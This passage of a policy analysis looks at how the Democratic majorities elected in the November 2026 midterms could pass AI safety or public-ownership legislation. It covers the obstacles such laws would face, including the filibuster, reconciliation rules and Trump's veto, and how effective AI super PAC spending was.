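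The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. They flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would have about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Bills now before Congress will lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

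A committee chair can stop most bills by refusing to schedule them. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, will probably replace Cruz as its chair. She wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and has said she would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard were too weak. In October she published a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill should have a better chance under her, although she may prefer to write her own bill.

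Senate rules let a minority block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republican votes. They might get those votes for safety testing, but getting them for government ownership of half the stock of every large AI company would be much harder.

Sanders might be able to avoid this obstacle because his levy is a tax, and Congress can pass certain tax and spending measures with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. But the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Congress would probably have to drop the commission's board seats, its duty to protect workers and the order to split up companies. The public might then receive dividends but have no say over the companies.

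Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat agreed, that would require at least 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. Congress overrode him once in his first term, on a defence bill. Supporters could attach AI rules to a similar bill that both parties want to pass, but this would work much better for a testing requirement than for a takeover.

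Democrats also disagree among themselves. Mesa notes that at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America won, alongside moderates who flipped Senate seats in states Trump had carried. In 2021 the party held the White House and both chambers of Congress but failed to pass President Biden's main spending plan. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the party's 2026 victory to frustration with Trump, so the result is hard to read as a vote for public ownership of AI.

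### Whether industry money still works

AI companies' allies spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), these allies wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

Their most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and ran for Congress. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (The Intercept, 2026), as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), puts the combined primary spending of the two biggest groups, Leading the Future and Public First, at $50.7 million. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went on supporting or opposing Bores, who lost.

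The industry's side then became more cautious. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI, had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. It reported having another $34 million.

Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and most of their spending on competitive races backed losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI groups lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow", but it is Leading the Future's rival and had an interest in saying so.

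The money may still matter. Republicans lost across the country, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. Bores's defeat could frighten other legislators even if the spending did not cause it. Sanders has complained that the companies are harder to negotiate with because they can spend against their opponents.

The industry would also have far more reason to spend money fighting a takeover than fighting state safety rules. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, half of the company is worth $625 billion. The $250 million that the crypto and AI groups spent on the midterms is 0.04% of that.

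### What the obstacles leave untouched

Most of these obstacles make it harder to pass a law but do little to restrain a president who puts pressure on the labs.

| Obstacle | Effect on a new law | Effect on executive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee control** | The chair can keep a bill from a vote | None, though the chair can investigate |
| **The Senate's 60 votes** | Blocks most bills without Republican support | None |
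| **The president's veto** | Blocks a bill without two-thirds of both chambers | None |
| **Industry money** | May frighten legislators | Probably small, since Trump can't run again |
| **Fear of losing to China** | Hurts bills that would slow AI, but could help a state project | Often gives officials a reason to intervene |
| **Democratic majorities** | Improve the odds for safety rules | Allow hearings and cuts to agency budgets |

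Fear of China can weaken support for some AI proposals and strengthen it for others. Johnson uses it to argue against a moratorium, and the White House was already warning that regulation could hurt American competitiveness when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill (Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). But the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI was also worried about China. If intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese lab had caught up, that fear could win votes for a government takeover.

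A crisis could remove several obstacles at once. Congress passed the Defense Production Act within eleven weeks of the start of the Korean War. A serious AI accident or a war over Taiwan might lead Congress to act just as hastily, with little time to add the safeguards that a state project needs.

Without a crisis, the new Congress can probably do more to expose executive pressure than to nationalise a lab. Democratic committee chairs could summon Lutnick to explain the delay of GPT-5.6, or demand the text of the voluntary accord, without 60 votes or Trump's signature. Officials might refuse to answer, and a court fight over the documents could last for months. But the labs' executives could also testify, and they would have to decide whether to describe the government's requests in public while their companies still depend on it for contracts and export licences.
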